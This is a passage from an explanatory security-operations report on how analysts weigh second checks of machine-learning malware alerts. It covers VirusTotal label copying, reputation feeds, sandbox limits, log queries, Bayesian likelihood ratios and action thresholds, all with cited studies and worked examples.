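Zhu and colleagues calculated how often one engine changed a label and another made the same change within seven days. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit often followed others, but no engine led all the rest. Following does not prove copying, since two vendors may have received the same sample or read the same report.

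The evidence is stronger for web addresses. In *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019) put 36 fake login pages online, half imitating PayPal and half imitating the US tax authority, the IRS. Within each half, the pages were identical apart from their random-looking addresses. Netcraft, Emsisoft and Fortinet flagged the same 26 pages and missed the same ten. Three separate analyses would be unlikely to divide identical pages in the same way, so Peng and colleagues suspect that some vendors copy each other's lists, though they did not confirm it.

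The model may have learned from these engines. Developers need more labelled files to train a malware detector than people can examine by hand. *Maat* (2020) describes how researchers instead derive labels from VirusTotal's scan results, using their own rules because there is no standard one. The labels in *MH-1M* also rely on VirusTotal. If several engines wrongly flag a type of remote-control program, the training data lists such programs as malware, and the model learns to flag new ones. An analyst who looks one up will find detections from the same engines that supplied the wrong labels.

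Researchers openly describe training models this way. Commercial vendors seldom publish where their labels come from, so outsiders cannot tell how often the products in a SOC are trained the same way. Some probably are, because vendors use one another's VirusTotal results to improve their systems. Agreement from such sources should change an analyst's mind less than agreement from independent checks.

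### Reputation scores and expiry

Threat-intelligence searches draw on lists called feeds, which companies, public bodies and volunteers maintain. Some feeds only list items that somebody has reported as malicious. Others combine the reports into a reputation score, which may depend on how many sources reported the item, how recently, and how reliable those sources are. As with a model's score, the analyst needs to know how the provider calculates the number before relying heavily on it.

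Old reports are a bigger problem for IP addresses than for files. A hash always refers to the same file, so a correct report about it stays correct, but an address can be reassigned. Suppose an attacker rents a server for a week and the hosting company then gives its address to a bakery. If a feed keeps the entry for a year, the bakery's website will set off alerts for most of that time, but if the feed drops it after a day, other organisations will miss most of the attack. Any expiry period a provider chooses will therefore produce some errors.

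Peng and colleagues found that vendors are slow to withdraw a label. After two weeks they replaced their fake login pages with blank ones and kept scanning them for another two weeks. The number of detections did not fall. Only four vendors withdrew any labels, all for PayPal pages, and two of these had started before the pages changed. Avira relabelled the PayPal pages it had flagged as harmless right after the change but flagged them again at the next scan. Vendors may be right to be cautious, since whoever set up a fake page still controls the domain and could restore it. But an analyst who looks up such an address gets a judgement about what it hosted weeks ago.

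VirusTotal has started to provide more of the underlying evidence. In *Enriched URL Reports* (2026), it urges analysts to look beyond "basic, binary reputation scores". The new reports come from automated visits with a full browser and include screenshots, records of network requests and earlier versions of the page. With these, an analyst could see that a page is now blank, or that it previously showed a PayPal login.

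### When the search finds nothing

Feeds contain only what somebody has noticed and chosen to share. For *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 practitioners who produce threat intelligence at five organisations. The practitioners described mostly manual work, and thirteen said it was difficult to separate an attacker's traces from the harmless activity around them. Mistakes in this step cause false positives for the organisations that receive the data. Vasan and colleagues also cite a recent measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence.

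As a result, different sources cover different threats. Van Liebergen and colleagues note that earlier studies found little overlap between threat-intelligence feeds, both public and commercial. They compared two much larger collections, the files submitted to VirusTotal over a year and the records of a security vendor whose customers had tens of millions of Windows devices. Only 1.8% of the VirusTotal files with at least one detection also appeared in the vendor's records. This is partly because a lot of malware changes slightly with each copy, so two collections can contain the same kind of malware but few identical files. But the lists of the ten most common malware families in each collection also had no names in common.

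Low overlap makes a second feed more useful, because it probably contains items that the first one lacks. It also makes an empty result less reassuring. In the same year, the vendor detected 11.9 million malicious files that did not appear among the VirusTotal submissions. The researchers looked up a random sample of one million of these on VirusTotal, and the service had never received 89% of them. An analyst who searched for the hash of one of those files would have found no record, even though a large security company already considered the file malicious.

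Harmless files are often unknown as well. According to an earlier study that van Liebergen and colleagues cite, 94% of the files in antivirus records appeared on only one device, and among these, harmless files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to one. That ratio does not hold for files that a model has already flagged, but it helps explain why an analyst can learn so little from a missing record. A lookup would probably return "no record" for both a company's own payroll program and a tool that an attacker wrote to use against it.

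Zero detections after a fresh scan is better evidence, because the engines have at least examined the file, but they can still miss malware completely. *AndroTruth* (2025), which presents a set of Android malware drawn from experts' reports, includes samples of the Gigabud family that no engine detected. Van Liebergen and colleagues grouped similar files and found 190,000 undetected files in groups where engines had flagged most of the others. They consider the undetected files likely to be malicious.

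Coverage is worse for unusual attacks. At least ten vendors flagged each of Peng and colleagues' fake PayPal pages in the first week, but none of the 68 vendors on VirusTotal flagged a fake IRS page. Some IRS detections appeared only after the researchers submitted the pages directly to vendors' own scanners. The researchers hypothesize that vendors have better training data for PayPal, which is a very common target. A fake internal login page for one company would be rarer still.

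An early result could also have misled an analyst in that 2019 experiment. VirusTotal did not show the vendors' first findings on the PayPal pages until the researchers requested a second scan three days later, so anyone who checked in between would have seen only harmless labels. VirusTotal now says its results immediately reflect new entries on a contributor's blocklist.

The practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed used machine-learning models mainly for behaviour they had not seen before. If others have not seen it either, the search will often return nothing for the verdicts that analysts most need help with.

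### The cost of uploading a file

If a file's hash has no record, the analyst can get the engines' labels only by uploading the file, and then no longer controls who sees it. When van Liebergen and colleagues studied VirusTotal, paying subscribers to its file feed could download any number of the files submitted in the previous seven days.

The loss of confidentiality may be greatest when the model has flagged a harmless file. A malicious file that criminals send to thousands of people contains few secrets of the organisation that receives it, but a harmless file might be a contract, a list of patients or an internal program with passwords in its code. Van Liebergen and colleagues suggest that people may avoid submitting files they know to be harmless because such files are more likely to contain private data. The analyst, however, is running the check because they don't yet know whether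 the file is harmless. Of the 18 practitioners Vasan and colleagues surveyed, 17 named the exposure of sensitive information as a difficulty in sharing threat intelligence.

Uploading a file can also warn the attacker. Malware developers already use VirusTotal to check whether engines detect their files. An attacker who has built a file for a single target could instead search for its hash from time to time. As long as the service has no record, probably nobody has uploaded the file, and when a report appears, the attacker knows that somebody has found it. The analyst takes less risk by looking up the hash, because a lookup doesn't create a report.

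VirusTotal sells a private alternative. According to VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*, only the submitting organisation can see a file's report. The service deletes files and reports after 24 hours by default, according to release notes from VirusTotal (2023). Private scans include a sandbox run and code analysis but leave out the antivirus engines, so keeping the file confidential means the analyst does not get the other vendors' verdicts.

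## What do a sandbox run and a log query show that the model did not see?

An analyst who finds no record of a file's hash can still run the file in a sandbox and search the organisation's own logs, since neither check requires anyone else to have seen the file before. But a real attack can leave no trace in either, and sometimes the checks only return data the model has already scored.

### What a sandbox records

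*What Malware Actually Does* (Andam, Grant and Kaabouch, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, that starts every run from the same clean copy of Windows 10. The researchers turned off Windows' own antivirus software. They also turned off automatic updates, because update traffic could have mixed with the malware's. They left the internet connection on to see which servers each program tried to reach.

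The resulting report covers processes (running programs), files, outside addresses and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Such reports can be very long. The median sample of BlackMatter, a ransomware family, touched about 5,000 registry entries.

Few of these actions are suspicious in themselves, so the analyst has to ask whether they fit the program's apparent purpose. For example, one of the files used in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) was WinDirStat, a free program that shows what is filling up a disk. Like ransomware, it opens a great many files, but it only reads them, while ransomware writes encrypted versions. An analyst can tell the two apart by checking the report for write operations.

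A model that classified the file before it ran had no data on what the file does when it runs. If the model and several antivirus engines all flag a harmless installer for its compression, a sandbox run can expose the mistake, because the installer unpacks itself and the analyst can see what it does.

### Why a quiet run proves little

Andam and colleagues submitted 6,835 malicious programs from 37 families to a sandbox and got a usable report from only 1,793 of them, or 26%. This was by a low standard, which required only that the program call at least two different Windows functions. The results varied widely by family. Of 65 samples of Vidar, which steals passwords and other data, 61 produced a usable report. None of the 200 Phorpiex samples did, because they briefly checked the environment they were running in and quit within seconds. An analyst who assumed that a run with little activity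 meant a harmless file would have released all 200.

Harmless programs can be quiet too. In the same study, 40% of them gave no usable report. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) ran 100,000 programs for *Does Every Second Count?* and set aside about 10% of both the malicious and the harmless ones because they did too little to analyse. The two teams used different samples and thresholds, so there is no general figure for what a quiet run means, but neither result supports treating one as evidence that a file is harmless.

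One cause is evasion. Some malware checks for signs that it is on an analysis machine and, if it finds them, stops or behaves harmlessly. Nobody seems to know how common this is. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2014 Symantec estimate that 18% of samples did not run in a virtual machine. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, cite a range of 40% to 80% for sandbox evasion in general.

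Other programs do little in a sandbox because it lacks something they need. NanoCore, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer, depends on an old Microsoft component that Andam and colleagues had to install separately. Even then, fewer than half of its samples produced a usable report. Blackmoon, which targets online banking, tries to insert its code into particular programs. Blackmoon quit in Küchler and colleagues' sandbox because none of those programs was running.

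A sandbox may also stop too early. To measure how long commercial sandboxes run a file, Küchler and colleagues wrote a harmless program that contacted their server every ten seconds, and submitted it to VirusTotal and other services. Over the next month, 32 sandboxes ran it, for between 30 seconds and four minutes at a time. Only four fast-forwarded through the program's waiting periods.

The researchers then ran their own samples for up to 15 minutes and found that short runs missed little. Of all the program code that ran in those 15 minutes, 98% had already run in the first two. Programs that kept running mostly repeated the same actions, as ransomware does when it encrypts one file after another. About 14% of the malicious samples deliberately paused at least once, but only 3% paused for more than three minutes in total.

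A program may stop doing new things before it has shown everything it can do. On average, only about 22% of a sample's code ran. The rest may handle errors, wait for an attacker's command or need a different computer. *PFUZZER* (Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni, 2025) reports that finding behaviour that appears only on certain machines still takes mostly manual analysis.

Short runs also miss many of the addresses that malware contacts. In a 2011 study cited by Küchler and colleagues, Rossow and colleagues ran malware for up to an hour and saw only 24% of the contacted addresses in the first five minutes. Two minutes may be enough to show that a file is malicious, but the analyst then searches the logs with an incomplete list of addresses.

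### The same file on another machine

Even a sandbox run that records a lot of activity shows only how the file behaved on one computer. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues measured how much a program's behavior varies between computers in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, using 7.6 million recordings that an antivirus vendor made on real Windows computers in 2018. The users had started the programs themselves, and the vendor did not know at the time which were malicious. The researchers later identified 2,424 malicious programs and 22,443 harmless ones, each of which had run on at least ten machines.

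Researchers counted actions such as creating a file or changing a registry entry, and compared runs of the same file within one week. For half of the malicious programs, runs in the busiest quarter contained at least 59 more actions than those in the quietest quarter. For harmless programs, the figure was eight. Such differences can depend on the machine. For example, the Ramnit worm used a flaw in a vulnerable version of Windows 7 to gain administrator rights, but skipped this step if it already had those rights or was running on another version of Windows.

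This variation affects the log search, because analysts often search for the file names they saw in the sandbox. Names from a single run matched 82% of the runs on other computers, on average, and names from three machines matched about 90%. Avllazagaj and colleagues therefore recommend running a sample on at least three differently configured virtual machines, and again after about three weeks. An analyst with an open alert probably can't wait three weeks but could start three runs at once. The data did not include network traffic, so it is unclear how much the contacted addresses vary, though the researchers expect them to vary more than the actions measured in the study.

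Kaya and colleagues used about a million recordings from the same source to test models that judge programs by their behaviour. When set to flag 1% of harmless programs by mistake, models trained on sandbox recordings catch about 95% of malware in sandbox tests, but they caught about 17% on recordings from real computers. Training on recordings from real computers instead raised that 17% to 49%.

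Part of the drop occurred because the real-world files were hard cases that the vendor's earlier checks had failed to settle. The researchers estimate that this alone would reduce 95% to about 60%. The models had also learned patterns that held only in a sandbox. For example, they treated very short recordings as a sign of malware, because evasive malware often stops early in a sandbox. A sandbox product that scores its own reports may therefore rate a file as more suspicious when the run shows little activity, which an analyst reading the report is inclined to take as a sign that the file is safe.

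### People and models with the same reports

Aonzo and colleagues tested how well people read sandbox reports with an online game. The players, 72 students who were novices and 38 experts, mostly from security companies, had an hour to classify 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and nine harmless. Each report started out blank, and players opened one section at a time, such as the network traffic or the digital signature. They lost a point for each section that contained anything. This showed the researchers what information people wanted before deciding. The reports were anonymous, so nobody could look up the hash, and 16 of the 20 had no antivirus labels.

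The experts classified 16.1 of the 20 programs correctly on average, or 80%, and took 29 minutes. The novices got 13.7 right, or 69%, in 44 minutes. Nobody got all 20. Both groups opened about four sections per program, so the experts did better with roughly the same amount of information. They needed 11 seconds for each new section, compared with the novices' 20. Among the experts, more years of experience made no measurable difference.

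Both groups had more trouble with harmless programs. The average expert misjudged 15% of the malicious programs and 26% of the harmless ones, while the average novice misjudged 25% of the malicious programs and 43% of the harmless ones. One clear sign of malice can be enough to identify a malicious program, but an analyst has to rule out every such sign to clear a harmless one. This is a problem for re-checking verdicts because most of the files that reach analysts are harmless. Players were also poor judges of their own work. About half of them, experts included, misjudged more programs than they said they were unsure about.

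The researchers then gave the same 20 reports to two machine-learning models, which they had trained on 21,944 other reports from the same sandbox. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other was a neural network. They got 17 and 16 right, about as many as an average expert, but relied on different parts of the report:

| Rank | Experts | Random forest | Neural network |
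|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network traffic | Resources | Resources |
| 2 | Processes | Services | Sections of the file |
| 3 | File operations | Header details | Network traffic |
| 4 | Digital signature | Network traffic | Libraries loaded while running |
| 5 | Registry changes | Digital signature | Header details |

The experts' ranking shows how often they opened each section, while the models' rankings show how strongly each section influenced the models' verdicts. Antivirus labels are missing because the researchers had used them to label the training data and withheld them from the models. "Resources" are the icons, menus and other data stored inside a program. The experts looked at them least, while both models ranked processes last. Aonzo and colleagues suggest that models rely more on the file's fixed properties because these are nearly always present. At least one kind of behaviour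 was missing from 83% of the training reports.

Experts and models also misjudged different programs. Both models judged a piece of adware harmless even though it contacted a malicious domain. Every expert who recognised it had looked at the network traffic, and some may have searched for the domain online. Both models also flagged WinDirStat as malicious, while most experts correctly cleared it. Most experts misjudged a component of the video game *Fallout 4* and a virus that infects other programs, but both models classified them correctly.

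The only clear overlap between the model's errors and the experts' was a harmless tool that the researchers had written. It opened websites when the user pressed certain keys, so it had to intercept keystrokes, as a password stealer does. The random forest and more than half of the experts called it malicious, which means an expert who reads the same report does not help much if that report is misleading.

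The researchers also retrained the models on the five or seven kinds of information that experts used most. For each program, they then gave the models only the sections that one of the top five experts had opened. The experts had been right every time, but the random forest got four of eight programs right in one version and five of 13 in the other. The neural network did no better. The test was small, and it put the models at some disadvantage because the researchers had to fill in the unopened sections with the most common values. Still, it suggests that an experienced analyst can work with a partial report that would not be enough for a model.

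Four reports included antivirus labels, some of them deliberately wrong. WinDirStat, a harmless program, was shown with five detections, and only a third of the novices who looked at them called it harmless, compared with 82% of the experts. A malicious program was shown with no detections, but all 28 experts who looked at its labels recognised it as malicious. False detections seem to have misled the experts more than missing ones did.

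These scores measure how well people read a good report. Aonzo and colleagues picked programs that ran properly and whose reports contained enough evidence to reach the right answer. The malware in Andam and colleagues' study usually left much less to read.

### A log query, step by step

Suppose a model flags a program called sync.exe, and the alert contains only an internal network address, an outside address and the time 10:42.

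The analyst first has to find the machine, by checking the log of address assignments for the device that had this internal address at 10:42. It was a laptop in the finance office. Networks reuse internal addresses, so looking up which device has the address now could lead to the wrong computer.

The analyst next checks the parent process, the program that started sync.exe. The laptop's process log shows that Word started a script, and the script started sync.exe 20 seconds after somebody opened an email attachment. Documents rarely have a good reason to start a program this way. If the parent had been the company's software-distribution service, the analyst would suspect a planned installation and call the IT department.

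The login records then identify the user, a payroll clerk who had logged in at 8:55. The analyst can phone the clerk to ask about the attachment. The account also matters because an attacker who controls the laptop may be able to open whatever the clerk can, including everyone's salary details.

Finally, the analyst searches the firewall log for every machine that has contacted the same outside address in the past 30 days. Two other laptops did so that morning, and neither raised an alert. The model could not have shown this because it scored only one program on one computer. If the search had returned 400 computers that contact the address every night, the address would most likely belong to an ordinary service, and the analyst could check the parent process on a few of them to help confirm it.

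Logs can also show that an attack failed. In Kersten and colleagues' study of junior analysts, the analysts dismissed alerts in 24 investigations because the log contained the code 404, meaning the requested page did not exist. This is quick and often sensible, as long as the analyst checks that no other request succeeded.

### What missing logs hide

If the search for the outside address finds nothing, either no machine contacted it or no log recorded the contact. For instance, a computer without a security agent leaves no process records, so the firewall log may show that the computer reached the address but not which program was responsible. An employee working from home may also connect to the internet without going through the company's firewall.

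Short-lived logs cause a different kind of mistake. Suppose the firewall log goes back 30 days and the attacker got in 40 days ago. The search will still find machines, but it will miss the first contact. The analyst may then mistake a later victim for the starting point and leave the real entry point open. If records of address assignments go back only a week, an older alert may lead to an internal address that nobody can match to a device.

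An analyst can test an empty result by searching for something that should be there, such as the same laptop's ordinary web traffic that morning. If that is missing too, the log has a gap. The analyst can also search for more than the names and addresses from one sandbox run, since both lists are probably incomplete. In the example, the analyst could look for other computers where Word started a script.

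### A tool for running the queries

Analysts often skip searches that would take only a moment. In the 400 investigations Kersten and colleagues studied, analysts nearly always looked into the affected machine but considered related alerts in only 48% of cases. Only one of the five analysts searched the SIEM to see how often an alert had occurred before. The others relied on memory, if they considered the question at all.

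The researchers then built a four-tab panel into the SIEM. The tabs cover what the alert's rule detects and whether it is relevant to the customer, related alerts, the affected machine, and evidence of the attack. The panel fills in simple facts automatically and prepares queries that the analyst can run with one click, such as one that counts earlier occurrences of the alert. Analysts tick off each item as they finish it.

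About a year after the first experiment, four new interns used the panel on 18 of the same alerts, in 36 investigations total. The share of investigations that considered related alerts rose from 50% to 100% for alerts from real attacks, and from 48% to 75% for other alerts. The new interns also always checked what the rule detects, which the first group had done about half the time. They took a median of 5.5 actions to investigate real attacks, compared with eight in the first experiment.

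The panel did not reduce the work on harmless alerts. One analyst found that no connection had succeeded, investigated the attacker's address anyway, and then dismissed the alert for the original reason. Kersten and colleagues suggest leaving such simple alerts to automation.

They did not report whether the panel led to more correct decisions. Their earlier work gives some reason to expect that it did, because the odds of a correct classification were 167% higher when junior analysts followed the same four steps. But all the alerts came from written rules, and the tab that explains the rule would have much less to show for a model's alert.

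### When the evidence is independent

A check is independent if it is no more likely to err on items the first detector got wrong than on other items. Whether a sandbox run or a log query is independent depends largely on what the detector has already examined. Kaya and colleagues describe the usual order in antivirus products. Blocklists and signatures come first, followed by a model that examines the file without running it. If the file is still unresolved and the user opens it, another model monitors what the file does on the computer.

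A sandbox run provides new evidence if the verdict came from the model that examines files without running them, but it may just repeat what the model already detected if the verdict came from the one that monitors behaviour. For example, the behavioural model might flag the harmless keyboard tool from Aonzo and colleagues' game because it intercepts keystrokes. An analyst who runs the tool in a sandbox and sees it intercept keystrokes could feel reassured that the model was right, although the run has added nothing. It would be more useful to find out whether the tool stores the keystrokes or sends them anywhere.

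A sandbox may also include its own model. Andam and colleagues built a classifier that scores sandbox reports, and in testing it flagged 16 of 109 harmless programs as malicious. A language model then receives the classifier's verdict and the data, and writes an explanation for the analyst. None of the 20 explanations the researchers checked contradicted the verdict, so the score and the explanation should count as one piece of evidence.

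Log queries have the same weakness. If a model flagged a login because it came from an unfamiliar country at 3 a.m., the login record will show the same country and time. A travel booking or a call to the employee would be a better check. Similarly, the process records in the SIEM often come from the same security agent whose model raised the alert. Avllazagaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could fail to record malware that takes over the core of the operating system. The agent's model and its logs would then miss the same activity, but a separate firewall could still record the traffic.

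## How far should a second check change the analyst's mind?

After a second check, the analyst has two results and needs to know how likely the file is to be malicious. The analyst can calculate this probability with Bayes' rule, using three figures: how likely the file was to be malicious before the check, how often the check flags malicious files, and how often it flags harmless ones. Analysts seldom know these figures exactly. The example below uses invented figures to show how much the answer depends on whether the check makes the same mistakes as the detector.

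### Agreement between two detectors

Suppose 100 of 100,000 files are malicious, and a machine-learning detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless files. It therefore flags 95 malicious files and 999 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged file is malicious is 95 in 1,094, or about 8.7%.

Overlooking how rare malicious files are, and so guessing a much higher number, is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector caught both and raised a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be.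 *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector for malicious commands produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and that they later traced these to the base rate.

Now the analyst runs a second check on all 1,094 flagged files. The check catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If it is independent of the detector, the 2% rate also applies to the harmless files that the detector wrongly flagged. The check then flags about 86 of the 95 malicious files and 20 of the 999 harmless ones, so a file flagged by both tools has about an 81% chance of being malicious.

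The calculation is shorter with odds. Before the check, the odds that the file is malicious are 95 to 999. The check is 45 times as likely to flag a malicious file as a harmless one (90% divided by 2%), so a flag from the check multiplies the odds by 45. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, calls this multiplier the likelihood ratio.

Suppose instead that the check repeats 40% of the detector's false positives, perhaps because both react to the same compression program. It still flags about 86 malicious files, but also 400 harmless ones. Agreement then multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by only 2.25, raising the probability from 8.7% to about 18%.

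The check's overall error rate may not reveal this problem. A tool that wrongly flags 2% of all harmless files makes about 2,000 mistakes in this example, and 400 of those could easily be among the detector's 999 false alarms. The tool's vendor could then truthfully advertise a 2% false positive rate, even though the rate is 40% on the harmless files that analysts look up.

### A clean result

If the independent check passes a flagged file, the chance that the file is malicious falls from 8.7% to about 1%. The drop is smaller if the malware is new and the check detects only 40% of it, while still flagging 2% of harmless files. The check then misses 57 of the 95 malicious files, and a file it passes still has about a 5.5% chance of being malicious. The primer similarly warns physicians that a test may be less sensitive in the early stages of a disease.

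*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) includes a prompt instructing an automated triage system not to close an alert solely because corroborating evidence is lacking.

### How to measure dependence

To find out whether the right figure is 2% or 40%, someone has to collect files the detector flagged, establish which were harmless, and count how many of those the check also flags. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes the medical equivalent, in which researchers measure the second test's performance separately in patients who tested positive on the first test and in those who tested negative. It adds that researchers rarely do this.

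Developers often assume independence because it simplifies the calculation. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) estimates detectors' error rates without knowing which files are malicious, but its method assumes that the detectors decide independently, which it acknowledges may not always be true. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) avoids the assumption. To estimate how much malware a combination of VirusTotal engines would catch, it counts the files that at least one of them flagged instead of multiplying their separate rates. Engineers face the same difficulty when they run several versions of a program so that one can cover for another's failure. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of that research by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports that the assumption of independent failures has proved untenable and that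 the actual dependence is hard to assess.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the check's error rate. If the detector has flagged 100 harmless files and the check also flags two of them, the 95% confidence interval for the check's error rate on such files runs from about 0.2% to 7%. In the example, the chance that a file flagged by both is malicious could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 97%.

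### The action threshold

An analyst who puts the chance at 18% still has to decide whether to act. Isolating a computer costs its user working time, which is a waste if the file was harmless. Leaving the computer alone lets an attack continue if the file was malicious. Call the cost of needless action N, the cost of a missed attack M and the probability that the file is malicious p. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × N and doing nothing costs p × M. The two are equal when

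p = N / (N + M)

Above this probability, which is the action threshold, acting is cheaper.

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. This could be true of a server that controls a production line, where a needless shutdown might do as much harm as an attack. At 8.7%, the analyst leaves the server running. If the independent check also flags the file, the probability rises to 81% and the analyst shuts the server down. If the dependent check flags it, the probability rises only to 18% and the server stays on. The probability has about doubled, and the analyst may feel much surer that something is wrong, but neither a flag nor a clean result from the dependent check would change the decision.

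Physicians have the same problem with some tests. In the primer's example, a man with a typical pattern of chest pain has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An exercise test would raise that to 98% or lower it to 76%, and most physicians would start treatment either way.

A check that is useless at one threshold can be useful at another. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. The example's 8.7% is just below this, so even the dependent check can tip the decision. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, use a ratio of 500 to one, which implies a threshold of about 0.2%. At that threshold, the analyst should act on every flagged file immediately, because none of the three checks could lower the probability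 enough to justify leaving a file alone.

| Second check | Chance of malice if it flags the file | Chance of malice if it passes the file | Can it change the decision at 50%? | At 9.1%? | At 0.2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1.0% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeats 40% of the detector's false positives | 18% | 1.6% | No | Yes | No |
| Independent, but recognises only 40% of malware | 66% | 5.5% | Yes | Yes | No |

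Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their threshold in a simulation with public network data. One of their models missed 23,693 attacks when it escalated everything it scored at 50% or more. With a threshold of 9.1%, and scores adjusted to match real frequencies, it missed 2,286, while false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. The researchers also added a safeguard that escalates alerts with uncertain scores, defined as 45% to 55%, but it could not have made any difference because those scores are already far above the threshold. The simulation involved no analysts, so it did not test whether people would follow such a rule.

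In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies in which physicians said how likely tuberculosis would have to be before they treated it. Most gave figures between 20% and 50%, whereas calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment gave 2% to 3%. One possible explanation is that causing harm by treating bothers physicians more than allowing harm by not treating. An analyst who dreads shutting down a server could likewise wait for too much evidence before acting. The outsourced SOC's analysts who reported many alarms for fear of missing a real attack seem to have made the opposite mistake, although much of the burden fell on the customer.

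### When a check is worth its cost

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, turns this reasoning into a rule for ordering tests. A test is worth doing only if the probability of disease lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, treatment would not be justified even after a positive result, and above the upper limit, it would be justified even after a negative one. If the action threshold is 50%, the limits for the dependent check are about 31% and 86%, so an analyst who starts at 8.7% should skip it. If the threshold is 9.1%, the limits are about 4% and 38%, so the check may be worth running.

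The check may still cost too much, as de Rooij and colleagues point out for tests that are expensive or harmful. To weigh that cost against the savings, suppose that a needless isolation costs $500 and a missed attack $5,000, which again gives a threshold of 9.1%. Without a check, the analyst leaves all 1,094 flagged files alone and 95 attacks succeed. With the independent check, the analyst stops about 86 of those attacks and isolates 20 computers needlessly. This saves about $382 per flagged file after subtracting the cost of the needless isolations. The dependent check stops the same attacks but leads to 400 needless isolations, so it saves about $208 per file.

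The analyst has to subtract from this saving the cost of the time spent and the damage that the attack does in the meantime. A 15-minute check costs $15 per file if the analyst's time costs $60 an hour. Delay matters only for the attacks that the analyst eventually stops. If waiting adds $1,000 of damage to each of those, the average is $78 per flagged file, and both checks are still worthwhile. If it adds $4,000, the average is $313, and only the independent check is still worthwhile, with a net saving of about $54 per file.

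The rule is therefore to run a check if some possible result would change the decision and the expected saving from better decisions exceeds the cost of the analyst's time and the delay. For fast attacks such as ransomware, acting first may be better. If the analyst can isolate a computer for a few minutes at a cost of $50, the threshold falls to about 1%, so the analyst should isolate it immediately and use the check to decide whether to release it. The user loses some working time during any delay, but the delay no longer helps the attacker. The security agent did much the same when it quarantined the accounts clerk's PDF converter.

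Published models often simplify delay. Ulvila and Gaffney assume every response is immediate and effective, and include any damage from slow responses in the cost of a missed intrusion. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) instead makes time part of the decision by analysing policies that set waiting times for responding to alarms.

When other alerts are waiting, an analyst's wage also understates the cost of a check, and the analyst should start with the checks that save the most per minute. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, tested a similar idea in a simulated web service. Their program ranked ten possible checks by how much each was expected to reduce uncertainty about the cause of an alert, divided by its cost. It stopped when one cause reached a probability of 80% and current evidence supported it. A threat-intelligence lookup cost three units and gave the same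 answer for three different attacks, while reading one configuration setting cost one unit and could identify an exposed administration page. Without a language model, the program reached a verified answer in 92% of cases at an average cost of 2.35 units. When it picked checks at random, it reached one in 75% of cases at an average cost of 6.4 units.

The environment was small and nearly deterministic, so the gap may be narrower in a real SOC. The ranking also measures uncertainty rather than the value of a decision. With an action threshold of 50%, the dependent check still reduces uncertainty on average, even though no result can change what the analyst does. The fixed 80% has a similar weakness, because it is the same whether the alert concerns a spare laptop or the payroll server.

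### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody in a SOC knows precisely. If only ten of the 100,000 files were malicious, agreement from the same independent check would mean a 30% chance that the file was malicious, instead of 81%. Axelsson acknowledges that the probabilities in his calculation are subjective and suggests measuring them in future work. Costs are also uncertain. Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies are reluctant to share them and recommend that each organisation estimate its own.

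Re-checking flagged files also doesn't catch malicious files that the detector missed. Ulvila and Gaffney calculated that adding a second, independent detector of the same quality would cut the expected cost of mistakes by more than two-thirds in a simulated Air Force network. Nearly all of that gain comes from intrusions that one detector misses and the other catches, so both must examine all the traffic. In the invented example, the analyst runs the second check only on flagged files, so the analyst never re-checks the five malicious files that the detector passed.

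The calculation also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the check. Suppose they learn that a SOC closes every alert that gets a clean lookup. They can test their malware against the same engines and send only files that pass. The check's catch rate might then fall from 90% to 40%, and an analyst still relying on the old figure would close 57 real attacks instead of the predicted nine or ten. Adding more checks of the same kind would not help much. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, cite a common argument that redundancy without diversity is useless against systematic attack.

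Researchers disagree about whether defenders need game theory to account for attackers who adapt. Decision theory assumes that the defender's choices do not influence the adversary, according to *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004). Game theory includes the adversary's response. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that firms usually incur lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often leads them to configure their detectors poorly. But game theory requires estimates of what attackers gain and lose, which are harder to make than estimates of the probability of an attack. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (2007) argues that decision analysis can handle strategic opponents just as well in many settings. A SOC that uses decision analysis would have to keep updating its estimates as attackers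 adapt, for instance by measuring each check's catch rate on malware from the past month.

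## How much time does re-checking take?

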